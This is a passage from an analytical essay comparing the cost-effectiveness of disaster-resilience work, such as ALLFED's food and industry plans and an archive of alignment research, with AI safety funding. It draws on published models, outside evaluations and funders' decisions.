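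Logarithmic returns also imply a point at which a donor should switch from resilience to AI safety. With Sandberg's industry inputs, the next dollar spent on resilience does 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety when total resilience spending is $100,000, and this advantage disappears at about $2 million. With the poll's inputs, it disappears at about $500 million. Under both models, initial spending should go to resilience, but the switching points differ by a factor of 250.

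### Who supplied the inputs

The poll took place at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018, after a talk on the subject. Audience members chose among four ranges for how much of humanity's future potential a global loss of industry would destroy. The highest range was 10 to 100 per cent, which the authors recorded as 30 per cent. Half the respondents chose it, so they account for about 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average. If they had all meant 10 per cent, the average would have been about 6 per cent.

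For the food paper, ALLFED sent a survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, including two who co-wrote the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these ties could make resilience look better than it is, and that some questions assumed preparation would help. They kept the answers because they thought several people's judgements would still be more balanced than their own alone.

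The two authors who worked for ALLFED had a stake in the outcome, and so did Joshua Pearce, who had written earlier papers with Denkenberger on the same measures. Sandberg worked elsewhere, and his inputs are less favourable to the industry programme. He differed even more from the survey respondents on smaller disasters. They thought a 10 per cent food shortfall would reduce the future's value by 13 per cent on average, while he thought 0.03 per cent. The first industry model uses the 13 per cent figure for disasters that stop a tenth of the world's industry, although a loss of factories need not cause a food shortage. As a result, such disasters matter about as much in that model as a global loss of industry.

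To test their conclusion, the authors moved the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. The next dollar spent on the industry programme kept its advantage until they had changed seven inputs in the first model or four in Sandberg's. Sandberg's result is less robust than this suggests. By simple multiplication, three plausible changes cut the programme's advantage in his model from 20 to just under 1: preparations that last 5 years instead of 20, a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.09, and a programme that prevents 1 per cent of the damage instead of 3.

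Preparation could also backfire by making leaders less afraid of war. The estimate of this effect for the food programme draws on the Cold War, when research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold. Arsenals then shrank by about 20 per cent, which might have lowered the damage from a war by 10 per cent. If leaders respond this weakly to a tenfold change in expected deaths, a food plan should lose only about 1 per cent of its benefit. The survey model uses a cautious 4 per cent, and Sandberg's uses 0.4 per cent. Even a much larger effect would not change the comparison with AI safety.

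### Three outside evaluations

The Unjournal, a project that pays experts to evaluate research in public, chose the food paper for its first evaluation. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (david_reinstein, 2023) announced the evaluation in February 2023. Sciety, a site that collects such reviews, published the three reports and the authors' response under the paper's title, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Anca Hanea, who specialises in combining expert judgements, rated the paper 80 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65, and Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40.

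Bates thought the subject was extremely important, but that moving money from AI safety to food on the strength of this paper would be premature. He objected mainly to the comparison with AI safety. The headline results are ratios, so a mediocre food programme looks excellent if the estimate for AI safety is poor. He would have compared each programme with doing nothing, and checked that the AI model produced results similar to those that persuade people to fund AI safety.

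The reply shows why that check matters. It compares its result with an estimate of the good done by the last dollar Open Philanthropy would spend, which was one future saved per $200 trillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar. The reply's own middle estimate for the food programme was 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. By those figures, the food programme does 40,000 times as much good per dollar, though the reply says about 10,000. But Open Philanthropy's figure is also below the 5th percentile of the AI safety estimates in the 2021 paper. Either Open Philanthropy was far too pessimistic about its last dollar, or the papers are too optimistic about both food and AI safety.

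Bates also objected to the assumption of logarithmic returns. He argued that if $86 million pays for inventing a new food, the spending brings no benefit until the invention is complete. The authors answered that early research costs little and makes success more likely, for instance by showing which foods deserve more work. This is a fair answer for planning and laboratory research, but not for a pilot plant, which produces no food until it is finished. Logarithmic returns suit the industry programme better, because a government could use a manual on hand tools even if nobody ever built the radios. If Bates is right, the relevant column in the table is the one for the whole programme, not the one for the "next dollar".

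Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40 per cent of the harm from a nuclear war, since somebody would also have to spread the knowledge and supply raw materials after the attack. The authors agreed that the cost estimate was probably too low and had already raised their own. A programme that cost ten times as much would reduce the average advantage from 20 to about 2 in the survey model, and from 10 to about 1 in Sandberg's.

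Bates also wondered why charity was necessary. If a new food would be cheaper than ordinary food in a shortage, its inventor could make a fortune, so companies should already be developing it. The paper offers a partial answer, which is that companies already make protein from natural gas and sugar from fibre but are not planning for global catastrophes. A charity could pay for that planning, such as working out how to convert a fish-feed factory to make food for people.

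Hanea asked about the assumption that food disasters and AI are independent, and whether a differently built model would give the same answer. The authors agreed that the two risks could interact in many ways, for example if militaries put AI in charge of nuclear weapons or if a war destroyed chip factories, but considered this beyond the paper's scope. Janzwood, who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague, did not judge the modelling. He warned that officials might think "84 per cent confidence" came from repeated trials rather than combined opinions.

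Denkenberger and colleagues said they had meant the comparison to attract money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. They had already written in the forum version of the 2021 paper that AI safety was more important and should receive more money in total. That is consistent with their results if funding has diminishing returns.

### Counting lives instead

Vasco Grilo doubts that anyone needs to measure shares of the long-term future. In a debate with Arepo about the civilisation calculators, he argued that extinction or permanent collapse is extremely unlikely unless advanced AI causes it. If he is right, nearly all the value of disaster preparation comes from the people it saves, and an ordinary estimate of lives saved per dollar is good enough. He would allow extra weight for lives saved when few people are left, for example by dividing the value of each life by the population.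 Saving a life in a world of 80 million people would then count 100 times as much as in a world of 8 billion.

Arepo replied that a disaster could ruin the long-term future without killing everyone. Survivors might regain modern technology but run short of phosphorus, copper or nuclear fuel, and then spend thousands of years with dangerous weapons and no way to settle other planets. Grilo accepted that this could happen but thought it too unlikely to change the ranking of projects. He also disputes the food paper's loss estimates. He expects a 10 per cent food shortfall to have a negligible effect on the distant future, a view much closer to Sandberg's estimate of a 0.03 per cent loss than to the survey's 13 per cent.

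AI safety isn't necessarily the cheapest way to save lives in the present generation. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that it costs between $16 and $12,000 per expected life saved, assuming an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people. They estimate $0.20 to $400 for preparing against 10 per cent food shortfalls and $900 to $7,000 for good global health programmes. These figures come from the same group and share many of the same weaknesses, and Grilo would expect far fewer deaths from nuclear winter than they do. But they are a sounder basis for funding resilience because they don't require guessing how a famine would affect people a million years from now. An archive of alignment research would do very badly on this measure, because it would save almost nobody alive today.

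### Shorter timelines and more money

Both papers count benefits over decades, although they acknowledge that advanced AI would cut those benefits short, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a disaster. If advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in two years and a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 24, preparations designed to last 20 years would be needed for only 5.6 years on average. With Sandberg's inputs, that cuts the value of the industry programme as a whole from 0.2 to about 0.06 times that of AI safety, and the value of the next dollar from 20 to about 6 times.

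The food programme loses more, because Sandberg expected it to last 75 years. On the same forecast, its cost-effectiveness as a multiple of AI safety's falls from 10 to about 0.9 for the whole programme, and from 100 to about 9 for the next dollar. Grilo's simulation gave a yearly chance of about 0.055 per cent for a nuclear war that left the world short of food, roughly a ninth of Sandberg's figure for full-scale war. With Grilo's figure, the next dollar spent on food would do about as much good as one spent on AI safety. That figure is probably too low here, because better food plans could also save many lives in a less severe winter. If MacAskill is right that AI will take a long time to protect people against war and disease, much of the original benefit returns.

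These adjustments leave out preparation time and hold the value of AI safety fixed, though that estimate is also out of date. The 2022 paper put AI safety spending at about $10 million a year. At that rate, it would have taken 300 years to reach the $3 billion in the model. If returns are logarithmic and total AI safety spending before the transition reaches $9 billion, the next dollar is worth a third as much as the papers assumed, and all the multiples in the table triple.

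Other changes to the model's assumptions would raise the estimated value of AI safety. Replacing its 5.4 per cent risk with Ord's 10 per cent would nearly double the value, and using 50 per cent would multiply it by about nine. The model's $6 million cost per researcher covers a whole career, most of which would come too late if AI arrives in two years. A donor today might instead pay for two years of one person's work, or for computing time for automated researchers like those Chen and colleagues tested. Nobody knows how much either would reduce the risk, so the published range for AI safety could be much too high or much too low.

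### A rough price for an archive

Neither paper estimates the value of preserving alignment research, but a simple estimate for an archive can use the quantities introduced earlier:

benefit per dollar = *c* × *r* × *f* × *d* / *K*.

Here *c*, *r* and *d* mean the same as before, and *K* is the cost. The new term, *f*, combines the earlier *l* and *s*, and is the chance that people find and use material they would otherwise have lacked. All the inputs below are illustrative and assume an archive that costs $5 million.

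| Input | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse before the transition is over (*c*) | 1% | 0.3% |
| Advanced AI returns (*r*) | 90% | 80% |
| Material found and used (*f*) | 20% | 5% |
| Cut in second-attempt risk (*d*) | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Total benefit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Benefit per dollar | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues gave a range in 2021 of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹² of the future per dollar. The range's logarithmic midpoint is 2 × 10⁻¹³, and its average is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹² if the estimates are lognormally distributed. The favourable archive is above the whole range and does about five times as much good per dollar as the average. The unfavourable archive is below the midpoint and does less than a tenth as much good per dollar as the average.

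It is hard to defend every step of the favourable case. The chance of collapse would reach 1 per cent after just over three years at the higher yearly risk discussed earlier, or after about 11 years at the lower one. But a cut of two percentage points would take about 20 separate results, each as useful as the training recipe considered above. With only one such result in the archive, *d* would be 0.1 points, and the favourable estimate would fall to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. However, the formula leaves out setbacks after the transition. If there were a 9 per cent chance of one, and the archive were equally useful then, including it would multiply the favourable estimate by ten. But an archive finished today would probably be less useful by then, unless somebody kept adding to it.

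The comparison can't settle whether an archive is better than AI safety, because it compares two invented cases with a range based on old and uncertain guesses, and plausible changes to either side are larger than the gap between them. But it does show which beliefs matter. Somebody who thinks an archive is worth $5 million must expect a later civilisation to find it, understand it and be considerably safer for having read it, however likely they think collapse is.

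A much smaller archive is easier to justify. Suppose $50,000 pays for printing the most important papers, writing an introduction for people who have never seen a computer, and sending copies to libraries in several countries, and that this provides a fifth of the benefit of the $5 million archive. Even with the unfavourable inputs, the benefit would be about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, somewhat above the average for AI safety. The remaining $4.95 million would buy the other four-fifths at only about 1 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. But if alignment researchers had to assemble the small archive themselves, their time could easily cost more than the printing, and two months of work by five of them might double the price.

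## The case for concentrating on AI

Opponents of hedging can accept that a collapse is possible and still argue that AI safety has few trained people and perhaps little time, so those people should stay on AI and leave other disasters to others. The argument is stronger for researchers than for money, because funding for AI safety has recently grown much faster than the number of people able to do the research.

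### How many people the field has

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. If the technical side keeps growing by about 21 per cent a year, it will have roughly 750 people by late 2026.

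The count has errors in both directions. It lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The omissions are probably larger. Many academics study AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the label, and one commenter named Chinese research institutes as an obvious gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 1,282 AI safety papers at the research venues it tracked in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. That is about two papers for every technical worker in the forum count. Most papers have several authors, so the count probably misses many of them.

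The field therefore has at least 1,100 full-time workers and could have two or three times as many. It is still tiny compared with the AI industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Two per cent of everyone's time

If every alignment researcher spent a little time on disaster preparation, the total would be large, and much of it could be lost to coordination. Suppose 1,000 researchers each give 2 per cent of their working year. That is only five days each, but 20 researcher-years in total every year. If each person spends three of the five days finding out what the others have done and agreeing on a task, only eight researcher-years of useful work remain.

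An alternative is a dedicated team of five from outside the field, such as an archivist, an editor, a logistics planner, an agronomist and a manager. If they spend two months learning the subject, they do just over four person-years of useful work in their first year and five in each later year. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year and a team member $150,000, the shared scheme costs $6 million and the team $750,000. A useful person-year then costs $750,000 under the shared scheme and $180,000 with the team. Using the team also takes almost nothing away from alignment research.

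A_donor's 2022 proposal divided the work in the same way. The weakness of this division is that an archivist can't tell which failed methods are worth recording. A hundred advisers, rather than 1,000, would be enough to fix this. Each would be a researcher who spent one day a year choosing papers and describing what went wrong in their own projects, for a total of 0.4 researcher-years. Everyone in the field would also need to read an emergency plan, because each person has to know where to go. At an hour each, that would take about half a researcher-year. Together these tasks would take less than a twentieth of the time that the 2 per cent scheme would.

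Passing on tacit knowledge takes more of the researchers' time, but the field already trains newcomers to grow. Choosing some trainees who will live in New Zealand or Argentina adds travel and some awkward meeting times, but little extra teaching.

### Work with a deadline

Alignment research finished after the AI transition comes too late to make the transition safer. Plans for feeding people in a nuclear winter stay useful for longer, unless advanced AI removes the danger or produces better ones.

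Suppose a plan for feeding people after a disaster would be useful for the next 20 years, and the risk of disaster is the same each year. Finishing the plan two years late would lose a tenth of its benefit, while finishing a piece of alignment research two years late could lose all of its benefit if the transition to advanced AI is only two years away. Someone equally able to do either should usually do the alignment research first, even if the food plan is worth more in total.

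Urgency is a reason to postpone slow general preparation, but not a cheap archive that other people can assemble. If the archive is meant to carry research through a collapse that comes before the transition, it has the same deadline as the research. A copy planned for 2030 won't help if the collapse comes in 2027.

It also doesn't justify letting existing organisations close. The head of AI and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The argument was about AI safety groups, but it applies equally to a food charity that might have to rebuild a team it has dismissed.

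Coefficient Giving also hedges within AI safety. One team plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a theme, and their work spans short and long timelines. The foundation's head of AI grants expects most of the work to be worth doing even if AI takes longer. A funder can treat AI as urgent without relying on a single estimate of when it will arrive.

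### Starting and running a second programme

A new programme has to spend money on registration, hiring and learning the subject before it produces anything. Suppose these starting costs come to $300,000 and each project then costs $80,000, which is ALLFED's price for one full-time post with support. A $240,000 donation would fund three projects at ALLFED, which has already paid its starting costs, but none at a new group.

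Fixed costs are therefore a good reason not to found a second food charity, and also a reason to keep the first one going. If it closed, anyone who wanted such work later would have to pay to start again. Fixed costs matter less for an archive, because an existing library can store the boxes of paper, and the first box is useful even if nobody pays for a second.

The demands on attention are harder to measure. Each added cause gives an organisation's leaders more meetings and decisions, and makes the organisation harder to explain to recruits and donors. An AI safety group that also runs a farm in Patagonia has to decide whether to hire applicants who care about only one of the two. It also needs a rule for choosing between the research and the farm when money runs short.

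In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it lacked the staff to cover AI safety well and wanted to do that first. Writing an article about another cause would take time from an article about AI. Adding another cause's vacancies to its job board hardly competed with finding AI jobs, so the charity kept listing them, though with a higher bar. An AI safety group could judge hedges the same way, by how much staff time they take from AI work. Sending its papers to an outside archivist every month would take almost none, but the group should think hard before putting its research director in charge of a haven.

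These costs are a stronger reason for each organisation to focus on one thing than for the whole field to do so, because a separate organisation can take up what the others drop. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its change would leave other areas more neglected, and invited people to found, for example, a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. But if every organisation makes the same sensible choice and the money moves in the same direction, there may be nobody left to work on the other areas.

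### What advisers and funders have done

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its staff's work on AI, which it had ranked as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its reasons were that AGI might arrive within a decade and that there was a chance to influence AI before laws and norms became fixed. It would do little or no research on careers in other areas, except on subjects that bear on AI, such as AI's effect on biosecurity. It described the decision as a bet that might fail, and it still did not think that everyone should work on AI. The charity originally wrote of AGI by 2030 and has since said that it thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely, but it has kept the strategy.

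Coefficient Giving has increased its spending enormously:

| Year | Commitments to AI safety | Commitments to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On course for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. But AI safety funding did not displace biosecurity funding, which was a little under a fifth as large in both 2024 and 2025. The foundation is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare.

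The gap is in work on what happens after prevention fails. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for projects outside the foundation's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The fund has made more than 250 grants totalling over $400 million. Its priorities are academic research, building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks, and helping people move into such careers. The description mentions no programme for food, nuclear war or recovery from collapse. Biosecurity is a partial exception. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, April 2026) invited applications for work on preventing engineered biological threats and on better responses "should prevention fail".

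At the end of 2024 ALLFED learned that its main funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, would give it far less as the fund turned towards AI safety. In 2025 Denkenberger appealed for $800,000, about 0.2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. He claimed that the next dollar did about as much good in resilience as in AI safety, even on short timelines, because AI could cause the disasters that ALLFED prepares for.

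ALLFED (2025) reports that it halved its budget and reduced its team in June despite the appeal, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund continued to give some funding and Longview Philanthropy paid for a project on American policy. By November, the charity needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders to keep its core team and most important projects going for a year, according to *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (JuanGarcia, 2025). A group of donors had offered to match gifts up to $20,000.

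### Bargain or bad sign

The next donor can do unusual good by rescuing a good project that lost its funding because fashions changed, but should be wary of one that lost it because well-informed people examined it and found it weak. There is some evidence for both explanations in ALLFED's case.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported ALLFED for years and presumably knew its work well, so its decision to reduce that support deserves some weight. But the fund didn't end its support, and ALLFED attributes the cut to a change in the fund's priorities. The fund may have decided that AI safety had become a better use of its money without thinking any less of food planning.

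Open Philanthropy's refusal is harder to interpret. When people responding to Denkenberger's appeal asked why the foundation was not a donor, ALLFED replied that several of the foundation's teams had discussed the appeal and found no fit, and that ALLFED had never received a grant from the foundation or heard a direct reason. In 2026 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, said that staff time was the main limit on its impact and that it would turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A staff member could need nearly as long to investigate an $80,000 food study as the foundation's recent $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

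A refusal is stronger evidence against a project when the funder rarely turns down good ones. Suppose a food project is equally likely to be good or poor, and the funder rejects 99 per cent of poor projects. If it also rejects 90 per cent of good ones, because they fall outside its programmes, a refusal lowers the chance that the project is good only from 50 to 48 per cent. If it instead studies every proposal closely and rejects just 20 per cent of good ones, a refusal lowers the chance to 17 per cent. From what is public, Open Philanthropy's refusal looks more like the first case.

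Outside evaluations are better evidence about quality, and JuanGarcia lists several, including critical ones. CEARCH, a research group that compares causes, judged that campaigning for government policy on nuclear and volcanic winters could be about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities very roughly estimated that a project to demonstrate a rapid increase in food production would lower existential risk at a cost of $260 million per 0.01 percentage points, below the group's $500 million threshold. However, her 70 per cent interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Nuño Sempere, who reviews charities and forecasts, strongly disagreed with ALLFED's own estimates, but thought the case for having an organisation in the area was relatively solid. ALLFED chose which evaluations to list,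 so the selection may be biased in its favour. Still, none of these evaluators seems to consider the work worthless.

The change in budgets should also have changed how much good the next dollar does. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety are set to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while ALLFED's budget has halved. If returns diminish logarithmically with yearly spending, the next dollar now does a sixth as much good as before in AI safety and twice as much in food planning, so the relative value of giving to food planning has risen twelvefold. This estimate leaves out that AI safety has new uses for money, such as computing time for large experiments, and that short timelines reduce the years in which a food plan would matter. Even a threefold shift would be a good reason for small donors to reconsider resilience, though not for large funders to turn away from AI.

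The loss from the cuts is hard to measure. ALLFED submitted 16 papers in 2024 and released 16 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the lost half of its budget had funded little of value. Much of the research released in 2025 must have begun before the team shrank in June, and paper counts omit the food-security projects that the charity put on hold.

None of this is a reason for alignment researchers to change jobs. The shift in funding has made money relatively plentiful in AI safety and experienced people scarce, so it makes sense to divert a small amount of money, rather than researchers, to a neglected project.

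### What governments should pay for

Charities are also an odd source of funds for protecting whole populations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. For the United States, they expect a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

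Such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people. If Americans faced the same risk as everyone else, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation values a saved life at $7 million or more when it evaluates safety rules, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About four-fifths of that goes to Americans alive in 2025. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement that nobody can test, but the package would break even at about 0.06 points.

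Their cost estimate has no item for food or for lost electricity. But the planning that Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues proposed looks very cheap under the same cautious method. Their $50 million industry programme would pay for itself if it saved an expected 14 American lives over ten years. Sandberg's estimate of a 0.09 per cent yearly risk implies a 0.9 per cent chance of a global loss of industry in that time. The programme would therefore have to save about 1,600 Americans if the disaster happened, or one in every 200,000. Tested instructions for finding and treating water could plausibly save that many on their own.

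A government is also better placed than a charity or AI safety researchers to carry out such plans, because it has ministries for farming and energy and can order a fuel company to supply tractors before cars. But governments have had the same incentives for decades and have done little. Shulman and Thornley point out that anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, and that politicians win few votes by preventing disasters that voters don't expect. A charity can help by doing the early planning and making the case to officials. ALLFED priced a project on an Australian food strategy at $90,000 to $130,000. If $100,000 of such work had a 1 per cent chance of persuading a government to spend $50 million well, it would produce $500,000 of good public spending on average.

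The argument also applies to AI safety, since Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion for it over the decade. So it doesn't show that donors should favor AI safety over resilience. At its current rate, Coefficient Giving alone will commit about $10 billion in ten years, whereas no private funder comes close to what a government could spend on feeding its people.

Cost-benefit analysis would give much less support to havens and archives. Shulman and Thornley call things "pure longtermist goods" if they improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think governments should spend only as much on these goods as citizens are willing to pay, but an average of $5 a year from each American would still provide $1.65 billion. They are hopeful partly because of a survey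 in which 23 per cent of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, rising to 50 per cent after a prompt to consider the long-term consequences. However, no government has asked its citizens for this money, and people who agree with a statement in a survey may not be willing to pay a tax.

A national library could store an alignment archive for almost nothing, but its staff couldn't choose the contents or explain to a future reader why they matter. If governments took on food, power and perhaps refuges, AI safety researchers would only need to choose and explain the archive's contents, train some successors and make an emergency plan for the field's own members. On the illustrative figures above, this would take a team of five and less than one researcher-year annually, not counting the time spent training successors. It would cost about $1 million a year,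 less than 0.1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.
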